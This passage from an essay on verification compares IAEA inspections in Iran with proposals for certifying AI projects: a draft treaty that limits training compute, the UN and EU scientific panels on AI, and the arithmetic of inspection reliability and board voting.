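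The Council discussed the referral on October 27. Observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In November Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while President Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. The United States and Israel had already begun a second war in February. Iran says it will resume full cooperation once conditions allow, and the agency has suggested starting with small technical steps. In the last quarter its inspectors saw only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, which has never been the main concern.

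### Three bodies for AI

No IAEA for AI exists, but one proposed agreement and two existing expert panels, at the UN and the European Union, would serve some of the same functions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty-like draft from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward AI much smarter than people.

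| Body | What it can examine | Who makes the finding | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Nuclear sites, if the country admits inspectors | 35 governments, by vote | A report to the Security Council |
| Draft agreement | AI chips and the data centers that hold them | A coalition under a council that starts with the United States and China | A ban on the training; perhaps sanctions on countries that stay out |
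| UN panel | Existing research | 40 experts | A public report |
| EU panel | Evidence about companies' models | The experts raise an alert; the European Commission judges it | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

#### The draft superintelligence agreement

The draft limits training by the number of computing operations it uses. Training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and anything below 10²² would need neither. The upper limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

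With a limit of this kind, the certifier has to count chips rather than estimate a probability. Counting is made easier by the fact that few companies make the chips and frontier training needs thousands of them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in two years. Ten hidden groups of that size could reach the upper limit in about ten weeks if they could share the work efficiently. The coalition would therefore look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

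Counting operations becomes less useful as better methods let developers get more ability out of the same amount of computing. The draft would let the coalition change the limits, and it would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. Unlike an inspector's count of chips, the research restriction again depends on judgment, because someone has to decide whether a mathematician's new idea is a step toward superintelligence.

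The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades. The coalition's hardest task would be certifying that the danger had passed. Most termination triggers are meant to stop a project that is already running, but this agreement would begin with everyone stopped and leave the estimate of risk to whoever decides on the restart.

#### The UN panel

UN members agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI, and then had to decide how much control governments should have over it. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a compromise. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to governments or industry would write an annual report. A council of 40 member states could then amend its wording by a two-thirds vote on each change, and governments that disagreed could add footnotes. The aim was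 to get governments to accept the report as their own.

The drawback would be that 27 governments could rewrite a scientific finding. To reduce this risk, Morse and colleagues would have the experts' working groups publish preliminary drafts of their reports, which readers could compare with the approved version.

In August 2025, the General Assembly chose a simpler design: a panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarize existing research without prescribing policy. The panel covers only non-military uses of AI. It has no inspectors and cannot demand test results from a secret project, so it could at most warn that a type of project is dangerous. The United States and one other country still voted against appointing its members in February 2026.

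#### The EU panel

The EU's AI Act gives its scientific panel a more direct role in enforcement. If the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert". The Commission does not have to act on the alert, but it can demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

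"Reason to suspect" is a low standard, which makes sense because an alert leads only to a closer look. The growth limit on EcoHealth's viruses was also meant to prompt a closer look, but the grantee had to report on itself, whereas in the EU independent experts can issue an alert without waiting for the company.

However, they could not raise it about most state AI projects. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. It also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, so a European version of the Genesis Mission might also be exempt.

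### Why a government might let inspectors in

The best reason to accept an outside certifier is that rivals would have to accept it too. A government may believe its own project is dangerous and still continue because it fears that another country will finish first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A halt by both countries would be worth much more, but only if each could tell that the other had stopped.

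How good would the inspectors have to be? Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that its rival has stopped or is continuing in secret, and will stop only if it is 90% sure. Inspectors who never raise false alarms then report that they found nothing. If they miss a share *m* of secret projects, the chance that the rival has stopped is

1/(1 + *m*),

so they can miss no more than one secret project in nine. No single method may be that good, but two independent methods that each miss one in three would be just good enough together. The draft agreement relies on many methods, and it supports separate checks by the United States and China so that neither has to trust a shared inspector. By the same arithmetic, a clean report from Bushehr tells Iran's neighbors almost nothing, because a secret weapons program would be somewhere else.

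A reassuring finding can also help the country under inspection. If a trusted inspection found that Iran's uranium was still in storage, Iran could cite that finding to answer those who want to bomb it again. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

### Espionage, sovereignty and hostile votes

Iran's experience also shows why a government might refuse inspections. In November it complained to the IAEA about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). A list of sites made for inspectors would also help an attacker choose what to bomb. An inspector of an AI project might also learn how to build a better model, which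 a rival could use at once.

Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement could expose secrets. They hope tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually show whether a data center is training a new model or running an old one, without revealing much else. Until those devices exist, inspectors would need continuing physical access, so the risk would be greatest at the start, when the countries trusted each other least. The UN panel avoids this risk because it doesn't examine secret information.

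Sovereignty is a separate objection, because a government may resent outside control even if nothing leaks. Iran has barred individual inspectors and called this a "sovereign prerogative" under its safeguards agreement. Under the draft agreement, countries that join would keep using today's AI and would receive access to computing infrastructure and security benefits. The draft also includes a commitment to keep the research bans narrow. But Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead. The EU and UN panels avoid the sovereignty objection mainly by excluding military work, which makes them easy to accept but nearly useless for certifying that a state AI project must stop.

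Finally, a country may expect its enemies to vote against it whatever the inspectors find. Iran calls the board's resolutions politically motivated, and the same four Western governments sponsored those of November 2025 and September 2026. Requiring a larger majority would give an accused country some protection. But if the board had needed two-thirds of its 35 seats, or 24 votes, both findings against Iran would have failed, and the September 2026 referral would have fallen one vote short. Of the votes described here, only the 2006 referral, with 27 in favor, would have passed.

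The draft agreement keeps the deciding group small. While the United States and China are the council's only members, neither can be outvoted if they have equal votes. That should make joining easier for both. It also means that if one country's inspectors discovered a secret training run in the other, the accused country could reject the finding. The accuser could threaten to resume its own project, but doing so would restart the race that the agreement was meant to stop.
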